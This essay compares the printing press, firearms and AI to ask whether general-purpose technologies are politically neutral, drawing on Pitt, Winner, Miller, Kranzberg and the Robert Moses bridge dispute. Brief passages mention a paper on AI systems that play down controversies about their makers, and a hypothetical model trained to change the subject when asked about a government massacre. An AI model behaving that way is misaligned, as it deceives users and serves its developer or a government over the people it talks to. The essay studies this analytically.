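# Are general-purpose technologies politically neutral? The printing press, firearms and AI compared

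## What does it mean to call a technology politically neutral?

Philosophers and historians of technology have argued for decades over whether tools and machines have politics of their own or only the politics of the people who use them. Outside universities, the argument usually begins with the claim that something is only a tool. Noam Chomsky reportedly compared technology to a hammer, which can be used equally well to build a house or crush a skull. The mathematician Hannah Fry made the same point about GPS, a military invention that now helps people deliver pizzas. Heyndels (2023), in *Technology and Neutrality*, quotes both to show how obvious the idea seems to its supporters.

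Freese (2026), in *Technology does not contain its politics*, argues that the same AI could bring shorter working hours and wider access to knowledge, or could leave a few companies owning the machinery while everyone else pays rent. The outcome, in Freese's view, depends on who owns the systems, who may inspect them and who can refuse them. A papal text discussed in TechRadar's *Technology is never neutral* holds instead that technology takes on the character of the people who devise, finance, regulate and use it. Both positions emphasise ownership and regulation, but they differ over whether these shape the technology itself or only its surroundings. The New World's *The dangerous myth of ‘neutral’ technology* is harsher, treating neutrality as a convenient excuse for researchers who want to work on absorbing problems without considering the ethics.

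People who call a technology "only a tool" are defending the neutrality thesis, which holds that technologies have no moral or political character and that only their uses do. Miller's *Is Technology Value-Neutral?* gives the example of a knife, which can be used to kill an innocent person or to peel an orange for a starving one. On this view, the knife deserves neither blame nor credit. Miller reports that most academic philosophers of technology reject the thesis, while much of the public and many developers take it for granted. Joseph Pitt is one of the few philosophers who have defended it at length.

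On Heyndels's reading, the strong form of the neutrality thesis is that no technological object could embody a moral value. One counterexample is therefore enough to refute it, even if other objects, such as hammers, are neutral. On a weaker form, objects do embody values, but the values conflict and cancel out. Heyndels is not sure that it makes sense to add values up in this way.

So the strong thesis is fairly easy to refute, but refuting it settles little about any particular technology. Someone who wants to know whether the printing press or a chatbot is neutral has to ask in what way it might be political. There are at least four ways, and people in this debate often fail to distinguish them.

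### Four senses of "political"

The general term is political valence: any leaning of a technology towards one political arrangement or outcome over another.

A technology can be political in its purpose, when its designers meant it to have a political effect. City benches with high bars between the seats, for example, were designed to stop homeless people from lying down. A technology can have a slant, when its content favours some views over others. A school atlas might draw a disputed border where one of the two governments wants it. A technology can have a tendency, when its spread makes some political outcomes more likely, whether or not anyone intends them. Phone makers added cameras so that people could take holiday pictures, but once most people in a crowd carry one, a policeman who hits a protester is much more likely to be filmed. Finally, a technology can have a requirement, when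 it cannot work without a particular arrangement of power. A busy runway needs a controller whose orders every pilot obeys, however cooperative the pilots are. Langdon Winner's 1980 essay "Do Artifacts Have Politics?" made the larger claims of this type famous.

A technology can be neutral in one of these senses and not in another. The bench has a purpose but no slant, since it shows nothing. The atlas may have a slant but no purpose behind it, if the draughtsman copied an older map. A government leaflet that nobody believes has a purpose and a slant but hardly any tendency. Colour film is a real example of bias without evident intent. Miller recounts that manufacturers calibrated it with a photograph of a white woman, so darker skin came out in the wrong shades.

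Alex Karp, chief executive of the data-analysis company Palantir, said in an interview that its AI would weaken the economic position of highly educated, mostly Democratic voters and strengthen that of working-class men with vocational training. The New World took this as an open admission that the company's work will intervene in democracy. Taken literally, Karp's statement is a forecast about the technology's political tendency, which is distinct from its purpose. It would be evidence of purpose only if someone at Palantir had built the software differently to bring about this shift, and Karp's evident pleasure at the prospect does not establish that.

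Companies also call their own products neutral. According to *Corporate Loyalty* (2026), a paper on AI systems that play down controversies about the firms that made them, xAI has presented Grok as a "politically neutral" system. Grok is a large language model, an AI system that learns to produce and process language from a very large body of text, and that its developer then adjusts. xAI's description concerns political slant, while *Corporate Loyalty* uses "neutrality" for the slightly different question of whether a technology furthers the goals of its user or those of its manufacturer. Both usages differ from the neutrality thesis and are hard to reconcile with it, because a firm that can make its product neutral could also have made it partisan.

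### One rifle, all rifles, an army

A second source of confusion is that "technology" can mean a single object (a rifle), a kind of object (rifles in general), or the whole system of people and equipment around it (an army). A claim that is true of one can be false of another. Gun makers could build a rifle that fires only for a verified owner, but that wouldn't be true of rifles in general. An army cannot function without a chain of command, but a farmer can use a rifle without one.

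Philosophers mostly confine the debate to objects. Miller explicitly sets aside larger systems such as a state bureaucracy or a city. Heyndels suspects that this narrow focus helps the neutrality thesis, because if "technology" includes the people who build and run the equipment, it plainly includes their values too. That seems right, but it also makes the broad version of the anti-neutrality claim rather too easy to establish. Armies are obviously political, for example, but it is harder to say how much of an army's politics one could have predicted from the rifle.

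The distinction between object and system also matters for AI, because large language models of similar design can differ in who controls them. Some developers release open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone may download and run. Others keep the model on their own computers and sell access, which lets them change its behaviour for every user at once.

### General-purpose technologies

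The neutrality thesis looks most plausible for technologies with many uses, the most important of which economists call general-purpose technologies. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's *General Purpose Technologies "Engines of Growth?"* (1992; published in the *Journal of Econometrics* in 1995) defines a general-purpose technology as one that is used across much of an economy, keeps improving, and prompts further inventions in the industries that adopt it. The last two conditions reinforce each other. A better steam engine makes it worth designing new kinds of mill, and mill owners who want more power give engine builders a reason to keep improving their engines. The National Science Board's *General Purpose Technologies* (2018) gives steam engines, electricity, semiconductors and the internet as examples, along with the factory system and the discipline of chemical engineering, neither of which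 is an object.

Printing fits the definition of a general-purpose technology well. Presses produced Bibles, almanacs, official forms and maps. Printers improved the presses for centuries, and whole trades grew up around them. AI also fits, because the same model may translate a contract, write software and help design an experiment.

Firearms fit the definition of a general-purpose technology only loosely. They spread almost everywhere, gunsmiths kept improving them, and other factories later adopted the methods American armouries had developed for making interchangeable gun parts. But that benefit to other factories came from how guns were made. Guns themselves serve few purposes, mainly killing, wounding and threatening to do either. They are a useful contrast because they show that a technology with few uses can still serve many kinds of users, including both rebels and secret police.

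### Why the same technology can push both ways

Much of the political worry about these technologies concerns authoritarian movements, meaning organised movements of the left or right that seek or hold power without free competition. The term covers a party that wins seats in free elections that it plans to abolish, and the same party once it is in government and has shut down rival newspapers. Holding power greatly changes what such a party can do with a technology. Before it takes power, it has to reach people through media that others own or regulate, but once in government it decides who may own those media.

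The best-known sentence in the field is the first law of the historian Melvin Kranzberg: "Technology is neither good nor bad; nor is it neutral." Kranzberg (1986), in *Technology and History*, explained that technical developments often have consequences far beyond their immediate purpose, and that the same technology can have quite different results in different settings. His main example was the insecticide DDT. Rich countries banned it because it harmed wildlife, and they could afford the slightly more expensive substitutes. India, which had cut malaria from 100 million cases a year to 15,000, kept using it.

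Eric Schatzberg, another historian of technology, objects in *Kranzberg's First and Second Laws* (Schatzberg and Vinsel 2018) that this explanation amounts to little more than the familiar point that actions have unintended consequences. He prefers to read the law as a claim about technology as human activity, which is full of human values, good and evil. For political outcomes, though, the plainer reading has more content than Schatzberg allows, and some invented numbers help to show this.

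In a hypothetical group of 100 states, 20 would turn more authoritarian over the next generation without a certain new medium, and 35 would with it. We can then divide the states by who controls the medium when it arrives.

| | Turn more authoritarian without the medium | Turn more authoritarian with it |
|---|---|---|
| 50 states with a free press | 10 | 5 |
| 50 states where the ruler controls the medium | 10 | 30 |
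| All 100 states | 20 | 35 |

On average the medium raises the risk by 15 percentage points, so it has an authoritarian tendency. But the risk halves from 20% to 10% where the press is free, and triples from 20% to 60% where the ruler controls the medium. The average also depends on the mix of states. If the effects stayed the same but 90 states had a free press and 10 did not, the overall risk would fall from 20% to 15%, and the same medium would count as democratic. With 80 and 20, the overall risk would stay at 20%, and a researcher who looked only at that figure would conclude that the medium did nothing.

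In *On Good and Evil* (2023), the philosopher Luciano Floridi distinguishes a ball at rest because nothing is pushing it from a ball at rest because two equal forces push it in opposite directions. Floridi thinks technologies are sometimes like the second ball but never like the first, and calls them "double-charged". He is writing about good and evil in design, but the distinction also applies to politics. Saying that a technology has no political effect on balance is a much weaker claim than saying it has none.

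A technology can tend to produce a political outcome without requiring it. Even with the medium, 65 of the 100 states do not turn more authoritarian, and neither do 20 of the 50 where the ruler controls it. If the medium required authoritarian rule, no free state could run it. Kranzberg quotes the medievalist Lynn White, who says a new device "merely opens a door" and forces nobody through it, and replies that an open door is still an invitation. Both can be right, because White is denying a requirement and Kranzberg is asserting a tendency.

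The table also shows why a single case is limited evidence of a technology's effect. Of the 30 states that turned more authoritarian under a ruler who controlled the medium, up to 10 would have done so anyway, and the figures don't show which. A photograph of a dictator at a microphone therefore can't establish that radio made his state more authoritarian.

### How historians try to measure a tendency

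In an invented example, we can list the outcomes both with and without a technology, but in history we can observe only one of them, because nobody can rerun the sixteenth century without the press. Comparing places that adopted a technology with places that did not is a poor substitute, because adopters differ in other ways. A town that bought a press early was probably richer and more literate to begin with. Researchers therefore look for natural experiments, in which circumstance rather than choice decided who was exposed to something. Suppose hills block a radio transmitter's signal from some villages but not from others that are otherwise much alike. If the villages that can hear the broadcasts then vote differently, the broadcasts are the most likely reason.

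Often circumstance only changes the odds that a town adopts a technology. Researchers may then use an instrumental variable, a factor that changes exposure to a cause but is assumed to affect the outcome in no other way. Distance is a common choice. Suppose 60 of the 100 towns near the workshop that first built a machine buy one, but only 40 of 100 distant towns do. Later, 16 of the near towns and 10 of the distant towns revolt. Nearness led to 20 extra purchases and 6 extra revolts, so dividing 6 by 20 gives an estimate that the machine raised a town's chance of revolt by 30 percentage points. The assumption could fail if the workshop stood on a trade route that also carried money, soldiers or preachers, because nearness could then have caused revolts without the machine. In that case the estimate would be wrong, and the error could not be detected from these figures alone. The estimate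 also applies only to towns that bought a machine because they were near. Towns that would have bought one at any distance may have reacted differently.

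## Is politics only in how a technology is used?

A defender of the neutrality thesis could accept that a printing press made a town more likely to revolt. The defender would say that the politics belonged to the people who wrote the pamphlets and the people who read them and rebelled. Joseph Pitt, a philosopher at Virginia Tech, developed this position in a 2014 chapter called "Guns Don't Kill, People Kill". Costa and Andrade reject Pitt's conclusion in *On the Neutrality and Values of Artifacts* (2024), but call his chapter the most coherent defence they know. *Technology Ethics* (Robson and Tsou, 2023), an anthology for students, includes a newer piece by Pitt called "Value-free Technology?".

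### Pitt's challenge

As Miller reconstructs it, Pitt's argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. If objects hold values in any interesting sense, people must be able to identify those values from the objects.
2. People cannot do this.
3. So objects either hold no values or hold them only in a trivial sense.

Pitt argues that people cannot identify values in objects. Some critics of neutrality hold that the New York planner Robert Moses built low bridges to keep buses, and with them Black passengers, away from the beaches. Pitt imagines showing such a critic the drawings and asking where the value is. The critic can point to the bridge's height, but the drawings contain many other numbers, such as the depth of the roadbed, and nothing on the paper separates a number that carries a value from one that doesn't. The bridge itself doesn't show the value either, since it consists of bricks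 and pavement. Pitt asks what colour a value has and how much it weighs. On this view, Moses may well have been a racist, but the racism was in his mind rather than in the bridge.

Pitt also asks whose values an object would hold if it has many users. Virginia Tech's president may value the university's football stadium for the prestige, and the players may value it as a route to a professional career, while someone else thinks a university shouldn't have a stadium. Similarly, a person who hates war may still admire the F-16 fighter jet for the way it flies. Choosing one of these as the value of the stadium or the jet looks arbitrary. The design process adds to the problem, because many people make decisions about a jet, each with their own aims.

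Pitt does allow a trivial sense in which every object carries values. Suppose builders have a safe method of casting concrete ceilings, and someone proposes a much cheaper one. How much evidence of safety they should demand before switching depends on how they weigh lives against money, a point Pitt takes from the philosopher Richard Rudner. The finished ceiling reflects that weighing. But all human decisions involve some such weighing, so Pitt thinks that the values in a ceiling show nothing special about technology.

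Two more arguments probably convince more people than the one about blueprints. The first is that people with opposite aims use the same object, and even the same feature of it. Costa and Andrade note that paramedics save lives with mobile phones and bank robbers plan robberies with them. A phone that nobody else can get into protects the privacy of both. The second is that a murderer who blames the gun is making an excuse. Pitt, who writes that machines "don't make you do anything", thinks that philosophers who find values in objects encourage such excuses.

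Some moral philosophers would object even to the word "neutral". In *The Moral Status of Technical Artefacts*, the collection that contains Pitt's 2014 chapter, Kroes and Verbeek explain that traditional ethics judges only people and their actions. On that view, calling a gun neutral is as confused as calling it evil.

### Can anyone find a value in an object?

Miller rejects both of Pitt's premises. One is that values must be identifiable, and Miller objects that something can be there even if a person cannot recognise it. A blind archery fan may be unable to tell who is a good archer, but the good archer is still good. Miller adds that values in objects are often effective because people hardly notice them. For example, few passers-by think about why a bench has bars.

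Heyndels replies that the blind fan could learn a good deal from how an archer talks and how steadily she draws the bow. More importantly, "identifiable" can't mean identifiable by everyone. Most people could not tell from the code of X, formerly Twitter, whether it boosts its owner's posts, but a programmer might. To refute the premise, Miller would need an example of a value that nobody could ever identify, and Miller offers none. Heyndels's argument is stronger, but the dispute matters little here, because a political leaning that no engineer or historian could ever detect would hardly be worth arguing about.

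Pitt's other premise, that nobody can identify values in objects, is weaker. Designers sometimes write their values down. Miller mentions a team that listed autonomy and gender equity in its design documents for a computer game to teach girls programming. Miller answers the question of whose values an object holds with an example from the philosopher John Searle. A five-dollar bill is money only because people believe it is, but it remains a five-dollar bill even if one person disagrees. Similarly, a cross in a church is a religious object whatever a particular visitor thinks of it. The stadium is less clear-cut, but its size is still evidence that the university valued football, because a university that didn't would have built something much smaller.

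Heyndels thinks Pitt could answer these examples by saying that the wood of the cross has no religious meaning and that only the people who look at it supply one. For Heyndels, the real mistake is to describe objects purely in terms of physics, which leaves out not only values but also whether a hammer is broken. A hammer with a loose head obeys the laws of physics like any other object, and we call it a bad hammer only because we know what hammers are for. Historians can learn from letters and records what people made an object for, and anthropologists can even find functions that nobody intended, such as the way a totem pole strengthens a tribe's sense of identity. Heyndels argues that if researchers can identify functions, they can also identify the values that go with them.

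Pitt could still insist that all these purposes are in people's heads, and the disagreement then starts to look like one about words. Miller's best reply is that objects last. The New York subway has many staircases and few lifts. Its builders could have made it accessible to disabled people, but the city would now have to dig up much of it to do so. An official who cares a great deal about disabled people inherits the decisions of engineers who apparently did not. So there is a real difference between a value that someone merely holds and a value built into an object, and the disagreement is not just about words.

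The strength of this reply depends on how hard the technology is to change. The developer of an open-weight model can't recall copies that people have downloaded, so any bias in them may last as long as people keep using them.

### Dikes, speed bumps and hygrometers

Another way to refute Pitt is to find objects whose function is itself a value. In *Can technology embody values?*, Kroes and van de Poel (2014) ask whether an object can embody a final value, one worth having for its own sake, such as safety. They set mere usefulness aside because nobody denies that a knife is useful for cutting.

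Their main example is the sea dike. Its function is to protect land from flooding, which can hardly be separated from the safety of the people who live there. Engineers and lawmakers set the standards for dikes in terms of safety. By contrast, a knife cuts bread, which may keep someone healthy, but health is not part of the knife's function.

Kroes and van de Poel say that an object embodies a value if its designers aimed at that value and, as a result, the object can promote it in suitable circumstances. A pacemaker that is likely to kill its wearer doesn't embody concern for human life, however much its designers cared about it. An object can also embody a value without promoting it everywhere. A speed bump embodies traffic safety, but on a racetrack it would only make the driving more exciting.

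This refutes the strong neutrality thesis, but it is much weaker evidence that general-purpose technologies embody values. Another of their examples is the hygrometer, which measures humidity. Museums use hygrometers to protect valuable paintings, but using one in a greenhouse isn't misuse. Kroes and van de Poel conclude that hygrometers embody no final value, though they allow that a special "museum hygrometer" might. A printing press is much more like a hygrometer than a dike, because a printer who switches from prayer books to seed catalogues isn't misusing the press.

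Heyndels reports another objection to Kroes and van de Poel, from the philosopher Michael Klenk. If an object's values depend on what its designers intended, those values can never change. Most accounts say that Alfred Nobel did not intend dynamite for killing people, but killing people is one reason manufacturers went on making it. Heyndels's solution is to count users' intentions as well. Klenk instead looks at affordances, the actions that an object makes easy, hard or impossible for a given user.

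Tollon (2022), in *Artifacts and affordances*, finds Klenk's version insufficient and proposes grading affordances by their force. Some objects that Miller mentions suggest a possible scale. A wall around a luxury housing complex forces the neighbours to walk around it. A toilet seat that slopes forward, made to shorten employees' breaks, is merely uncomfortable, and a smartphone only tempts its owner to look at it.

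Affordances bring the debate closer to political tendency, since an object can make an action easier even if nobody intended it to. But an affordance concerns a single user, so to infer a tendency across a whole society we also have to know how many people have the object, what they want, and what their opponents have.

### How a gun changes a quarrel

Peter-Paul Verbeek, a Dutch philosopher of technology, makes a similar argument about Pitt's own example, the gun. He says a gun helps to define the situation by making the person holding it a potential gunman and the person opposite a potential victim. If someone is then shot, he thinks the cause is the combination of person and gun, though he adds that this doesn't reduce the importance of human responsibility.

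Miller agrees with Verbeek that technology isn't neutral but doubts that this argument will persuade anyone who isn't already convinced. Miller carried an M-16 for about three years in a non-combat military role, and it felt like "a heavy broomstick". The American writer Geoffrey Canada, who carried a gun as a teenager in the South Bronx, remembered feeling like a superhero and knowing that sooner or later he would pull the trigger. Miller asks which experience is valid.

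Miller and Verbeek may both be right. Miller's objection works against the claim that carrying a gun feels the same to everyone. But part of Verbeek's claim is about what a gun lets its carrier do. A person with a loaded rifle can kill somebody across the street, even if the rifle feels like a broomstick, and an angry neighbour who knows this has reason to behave differently. Owners differ in how likely they are to fire. A teenager in a dangerous neighbourhood would plausibly be more tempted than a soldier with an office job.

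The slogan "guns don't kill people, people kill people" is therefore compatible with guns having a tendency. An essay published by IEET, a technology-ethics institute, concedes that guns may not kill by themselves but argues that they make it much more likely that people will die in a particular way. Similarly, *On Guns and other Devices* calls a society where guns circulate freely a different place from one that controls them strictly. Both claims are about whole populations, so a defender of neutrality can accept them and still hold each killer responsible, but cannot then say that the availability of guns makes no difference.

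### Does blaming objects excuse people?

Pitt worries that attributing values to objects makes it too easy to excuse people. Miller replies that the neutrality thesis can do the same, since arms companies and dealers use it to claim that they merely supply tools. Albert Speer, Hitler's architect and armaments minister, told the Nuremberg court that he had dealt only with technical matters. In his memoirs, he admitted that he had exploited technicians' "often blind devotion" to their work, which he attributed to the seeming moral neutrality of technology.

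In *On Good and Evil, the Mistaken Idea That Technology Is Ever Neutral* (2024), Floridi makes the same complaint about companies that test driverless cars or chatbots on the public to see what happens. He sees this as an attempt to shift responsibility from designers to users, and says the same of guns.

These accusations about motive don't settle who is right, because a thesis can be convenient for arms dealers and still be true. Costa and Andrade suspect that people who repeat the slogan about guns usually like guns and don't really consider them neutral, but that wouldn't make the slogan false.

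A better answer to Pitt is that blaming one person more doesn't mean blaming another less. A court can convict the man who fired a shot and still ask whether the manufacturer should have fitted a better safety catch. Heyndels holds that only people are proper targets of blame, and that the point of finding values in objects is to remind designers that they can be blamed too. So Pitt is right that nobody should blame the rifle, but it doesn't follow that its designers left no values in it.

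Miller also claims that the debate matters in practice. If technology were neutral, an engineer asked by a government to build a death camp would have to weigh its possible good uses against the bad ones, whereas an engineer who thinks the camp itself is evil would simply refuse. But the first engineer expects the camp's owners to murder people in it, and so already has every reason to refuse. The two would disagree only in very strange cases, such as Miller's example of a plague of flesh-eating zombies. The debate probably matters more in everyday design, because engineers who believe that only users bring values to technology have little reason to ask which users they are designing for.

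### The Values-Principle

Miller's Values-Principle is a test for whether a particular object embodies a value. It has three conditions: the object performs a value-laden function, it needs certain physical features to perform that function effectively, and those features have no other reasonable justification.

The furnaces in the Nazi death camps clearly meet these conditions. Miller draws on the philosopher Eric Katz, who compared them with ordinary corpse furnaces. The camp furnaces had extra chambers to speed up the burning, and they did not keep different people's ashes apart, since the Nazis never meant the ashes to be buried. It is very hard to think of a reasonable justification for this design. The benches with bars are a less clear case, because a city official could say that the bars help old people to stand up.

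The Values-Principle does not apply to an ordinary printing press. A press needs type, ink and a way of pushing paper evenly against the type, and each of these is justified because it helps to copy text, whether the text is a royal decree or a call to overthrow the king. But the principle can apply to an extra feature. Many colour laser printers add a pattern of tiny yellow dots to each page, which encodes the printer's serial number and so helps investigators trace the page. The dots do nothing for the person printing, and it is hard to see what would justify them other than their use in tracing.

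A hunting rifle has a grooved barrel for accuracy and often a telescopic sight, which help to kill a deer at 200 metres. Vegetarians and hunters would probably agree that killing deer is a value-laden function, so the rifle may embody a value, but not one that favours any political arrangement. Automatic fire, found on army rifles, is of little use to a hunter and makes sense mainly for fighting people, so an army rifle could embody a willingness to kill people. Costa and Andrade say that nobody could truly claim a good goal for assault rifles, though a soldier defending a country against invasion would dispute that. Either way, rebels and secret police can carry the same model, so we cannot tell from the rifle's design whose side it favours.

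A large language model consists mostly of parameters, numbers that training adjusts until the model predicts text well. The same parameters help to write a love poem, a police report and a tax program. They have so many justifications that the Values-Principle doesn't apply to the model as a whole. But if a developer then trained the model to change the subject whenever a user asked about a massacre by the government, the only apparent reason would be to protect the government, so the adjusted model would embody that aim.

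Suppose another model describes employers a little more warmly than trade unions, simply because the text it learned from did so. Nobody added this bias on purpose, and the parameters responsible for it also have thousands of other functions. The Values-Principle would not count this bias as a value the model embodies. Miller acknowledges that the principle is a sufficient but not a necessary condition for embodying a value, and that it does not cover the colour film example or an HP camera that followed a white woman's face but not a Black man's.

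The same limit affects nearly all general-purpose technologies. Each of their many uses provides a reasonable justification for their features, so they will almost always fail the condition that there is no other justification. Failing it is at most evidence that nobody designed their main features for a political purpose. It doesn't show whether they are neutral or have a political tendency.

Having many innocent uses may even strengthen such a tendency. A ruler loses little by banning a device that only rebels want, but much more by banning one that also prints school books and tax forms. The second device is therefore more likely to spread and to reach rebels. Innocent uses can also help the ruler. Few people would agree to carry a device that only reported their location to the police, but most people carry a phone. Costa and Andrade want designers to leave the authorities a legal way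 into phones, so that the police can catch criminals. Under a government that treats opposition as a crime, the same feature would help the police find its opponents.

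## How can politics be built into a device?

The low bridges in Pitt's argument come from *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (1980), an essay by the American political theorist Langdon Winner. Winner argues against the view that only the social system around a technology matters. He agrees that inventions don't shape society on their own. But he argues that if the surrounding society explained everything, a bridge's height or materials would make no difference, and political scientists could study it exactly as they study a tax.

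Winner uses "politics" to mean arrangements of power and authority among people, so a factory has politics just as a parliament does. He defends two claims. One is that people can settle a dispute through how they build a device or which device they choose. The other, which he considers more troublesome, is that some technologies require certain political relationships, or at least fit very well with them.

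### Settling a dispute with concrete and machinery

According to Winner, about 200 overpasses on Long Island's parkways are unusually low, some with only nine feet of clearance at the kerb. His explanation comes from Robert Caro's 1974 biography of Robert Moses, who directed much of New York's public building from the 1920s to the 1970s. On this account, Moses had the overpasses built low to keep twelve-foot buses off the parkways. White families with cars could drive to Jones Beach, a public park Moses had created, while poor and Black New Yorkers mostly depended on public transport. Moses also vetoed a railway extension to the beach.

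If Winner's account is right, the exclusion happened when Moses approved the height of the bridges, not when drivers used them to cross the parkway. This is why Winner thinks that asking only how people use a technology misses some of its politics.

Winner's next example is Cyrus McCormick II's reaper factory in Chicago. In the mid-1880s, McCormick spent an estimated $500,000 on pneumatic moulding machines that unskilled workers could run. The machines made worse castings than the old process, at higher cost, and the factory abandoned them after three years. By then they had destroyed the skilled moulders' union, which the historian Robert Ozanne says was McCormick's aim.

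Both stories involve a political purpose, but in McCormick's case the purpose was the buyer's. Another factory might have bought the same machines just to save on wages, so they probably fail Miller's Values-Principle, which requires that the relevant features have no other reasonable justification. A defender of neutrality could fairly say that McCormick put an ordinary machine to political use. The bridge story, if true, is better evidence against neutrality because Moses controlled the design.

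As far as Winner knows, nobody had a political purpose in developing the tomato harvester. Researchers at the University of California developed a machine that cuts the plants and shakes off the fruit in a single pass, and breeders produced tougher, less tasty tomatoes to survive it. The machine saved roughly five to seven dollars a ton, but it cost more than $50,000, and small farms didn't grow enough tomatoes to recover that price. The number of growers in California fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973, even though production rose. By the late 1970s, an estimated 32,000 jobs had been lost.

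The harvester is an example of political tendency. Winner thinks agricultural colleges had favoured large farms for so long that their successes regularly harmed small farmers and labourers, even though nobody was plotting against those groups. The figures don't show how much of the change was due to the machine. Farms were merging across much of American agriculture in those decades, so some of the 3,400 growers would probably have disappeared anyway. A comparison with a similar crop that people still picked by hand would give a better estimate of the machine's effect.

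Winner also separates the decision to adopt a technology from decisions about its details. The later addition of electronic sorters, for example, changed the harvester's effects on who held wealth and power in Californian farming. Winner argues that people have the most freedom when they first introduce a technology. After that, investment and habit make it hard to change, like a constitution once a country has organised itself around it.

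None of these examples involves slant. Winner mentions television only briefly, so the essay is less helpful for technologies that produce text or pictures.

### Technologies that need authority

Winner goes back to Friedrich Engels's 1872 essay "On Authority" for the claim that some technologies are political by nature. Engels was arguing against anarchists who wanted to abolish authority altogether. He asks them to imagine that the revolution has happened and the workers own the cotton mill. The cotton still has to pass through a series of operations, the steam engine still sets the pace, and everybody has to keep the same hours. Engels calls the machinery "much more despotic than the small capitalists" who employ workers, and says that running railways and ships requires obedience too.

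Engels's mill example shows less than the word "despotic" suggests, because he allowed that the workers might settle questions by majority vote, as long as each then accepted the result. So the mill requires coordination, which a dictator or an elected committee could provide. Marx, in *Capital*, even expected modern machinery to do away with the rigid division of labour in factories.

Winner distinguishes a strong version of this kind of claim, in which a technology requires an arrangement of power, from a weaker version, in which it is only "strongly compatible" with one. "Requires" here means practical necessity, in the way that a car requires wheels. Winner also asks whether the arrangement is internal to the technology's own organisation or external, in the society around it. Together, these distinctions give four types of claim, and people have made all of them:

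| | Internal | External |
|---|---|---|
| Requires | An atomic bomb needs a strict chain of command | Safe reliance on nuclear power may need a totalitarian state |
| Strongly compatible | Railways suit centralised management | Solar power suits local democracy |

Winner is most confident about the nuclear bomb. He argues that any state that has one must keep it under a rigid hierarchy that no outside influence can disrupt, whatever its form of government. This requirement is fully political, but it applies only to the people who handle the weapon, since democracies and dictatorships both have nuclear weapons. Winner worries that habits of secrecy and obedience could spread from the weapons programme to the rest of a democracy.

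The environmentalist Denis Hayes claimed that nuclear power may need a totalitarian state. This looks false, since France has relied on nuclear power for decades and is still a democracy. Winner makes a more careful argument about plutonium, which reactors produce and which can be recycled as fuel. Terrorists might steal it, so a government that relied on it would have reason to run background checks, tap telephones and employ informers. Winner quotes the legal scholar Russell Ayres, who thought that after a theft the case for "literally turning the country upside down" would be overwhelming. France also recycles plutonium, so the practice doesn't require a police state. It might still tend to weaken civil liberties somewhat, but one would have to compare countries to find out.

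Winner leaves the question of railways open. The business historian Alfred Chandler argued that they required managerial hierarchies, but others cited worker-managed plants in Yugoslavia as evidence that large industry could be run differently. Winner doubted the supporters of solar power, because its social effects would depend on the particular equipment and the institutions that supplied it. China, a one-party state, has since installed more solar power than any other country.

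The phrase "strongly compatible" is ambiguous. Solar panels might suit a self-governing village without making villages any more likely to govern themselves. The phrase describes a political tendency only if adopting the technology makes the political arrangement more likely. George Orwell's rule that cheap weapons favour democracy and costly ones favour despotism is a claim of this kind, and it concerns whole societies, not just armies.

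Even when a technology does require a particular kind of authority, the requirement can depend on circumstances. Plato and Engels both thought that a ship at sea needs a captain whom the crew obey, and Winner is prepared to accept this, but a ship tied up at the dock needs only a caretaker.

### Did Moses build the bridges low to keep out buses?

Most discussion of Winner's essay has been about the bridges, which take up only a few paragraphs. Joerges (1999), in *Do Politics Have Artefacts?*, traced the story to two conversations Caro had, one with Sidney Shapiro, an engineer who had worked for Moses, and one with Lee Koppelman, a planner who noticed the low bridges decades later and measured one with a yardstick. Joerges knew of no earlier source for Moses's motive.

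Joerges also argued that the bridges could not have had the effect readers imagine. Long Island already had a railway and many ordinary roads, so people could reach the beaches without the parkways. American parkways were also closed to buses and lorries almost everywhere. City Journal quotes a 1924 newspaper report that the Bronx River Parkway, which Moses did not build, had "only cars allowed". Engineers told Joerges that higher bridges would have cost much more. The historian Kenneth Jackson, quoted in History News Network's *Fact Check*, says the landscape architect in charge of designing the bridges attributed their height to cost.

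Woolgar and Cooper (1999), in *Do artefacts have ambivalence?*, printed a timetable for buses to Jones Beach. Berry (2015), writing on a historians' mailing list, recalls that they had discussed publishing it alone as "the shortest definitive refutation ever published". But the timetable refutes very little, because Caro had written that buses could reach the beach by local roads, though the journey was long and tiring (quoted in NYC Urbanism's *Robert Moses' Low Parkway Bridges*). Woolgar and Cooper did not think anyone could establish Moses's true intentions, and compared the story to an urban legend.

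In 2017 Thomas Campanella, a historian of city planning at Cornell who had doubted the story, measured the clearances of 20 original bridges and overpasses on Moses's Southern State Parkway and compared them with 20 on other parkways of the period. Those on the Southern State were substantially lower. Eastbound, they averaged 107.6 inches (just under nine feet), and four were under eight feet. Campanella concluded that Shapiro had told Caro the truth.

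These measurements count against Joerges's claim that Moses did the same as every other parks commissioner, but they are weaker evidence about his motive. If the bridges on other parkways were already too low for a twelve-foot bus, building these ones lower would not have kept out any more buses, and a wish to save money would also explain low bridges. Moses may well have wanted the bridges to exclude people, given the railway veto and Caro's report that Black groups found it very difficult to get permits for chartered buses. But the bridges probably excluded few people while the ban on buses was in force. They would have mattered more if a later government had lifted the ban, because it would then have had to rebuild the bridges as well.

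If the story is wrong, Winner loses the best-known example of a designer with a political purpose, but other examples, including the benches with bars, can replace it. The arguments about the harvester and the bomb don't depend on anyone's motive. In the same mailing-list discussion, James Sumner wrote that he had always found Winner's nuclear example stronger than the bridges.

Joerges would not accept this defence. In *Scams Cannot be Busted*, a reply to Woolgar and Cooper, Joerges (1999) says that Moses's intentions play no significant role in his own argument, and that Winner's view is doubtful for any object. He thinks a building's power comes from the rights people have over it, such as who may enter and who may decide, and hardly ever from its shape. This describes the ban on buses well but a nine-foot bridge poorly, because a policeman can let a bus past a "no buses" sign but can't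 make it fit under the bridge.

### From request to refuse

The sociologist Jenny Davis has developed a scale for differences of this kind. An early version, on the blog The Society Pages, came from a student's question about a wooden fence and a rope. Both mark a boundary, but anyone can step over the rope. *Theorizing affordances from request to refuse* (Davis and Chouinard, 2016) presents a later version with six grades: request, demand, encourage, discourage, refuse and allow. These verbs describe how easy or hard a design makes it to do something.

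Suppose an arched overpass crosses the direct road to a beach, with a clearance of nine feet at the kerb and eleven in the middle. A car five feet high can pass under it, but a bus twelve feet high cannot.

| Grade | Meaning | At the overpass |
|---|---|---|
| Request | The design prompts an action that people can easily skip | Car drivers tend to move away from the low edge |
| Demand | People must do something to get what they want | The bus driver must take local roads to reach the beach |
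| Encourage | The design makes an action more attractive | Car owners drive to the beach more often because no buses slow them down |
| Discourage | The design makes an action less attractive | The long detour puts off bus passengers |
| Refuse | The design makes an action impossible | The bus can't pass in any lane |
| Allow | The design leaves an action open | The car can pass in any lane |

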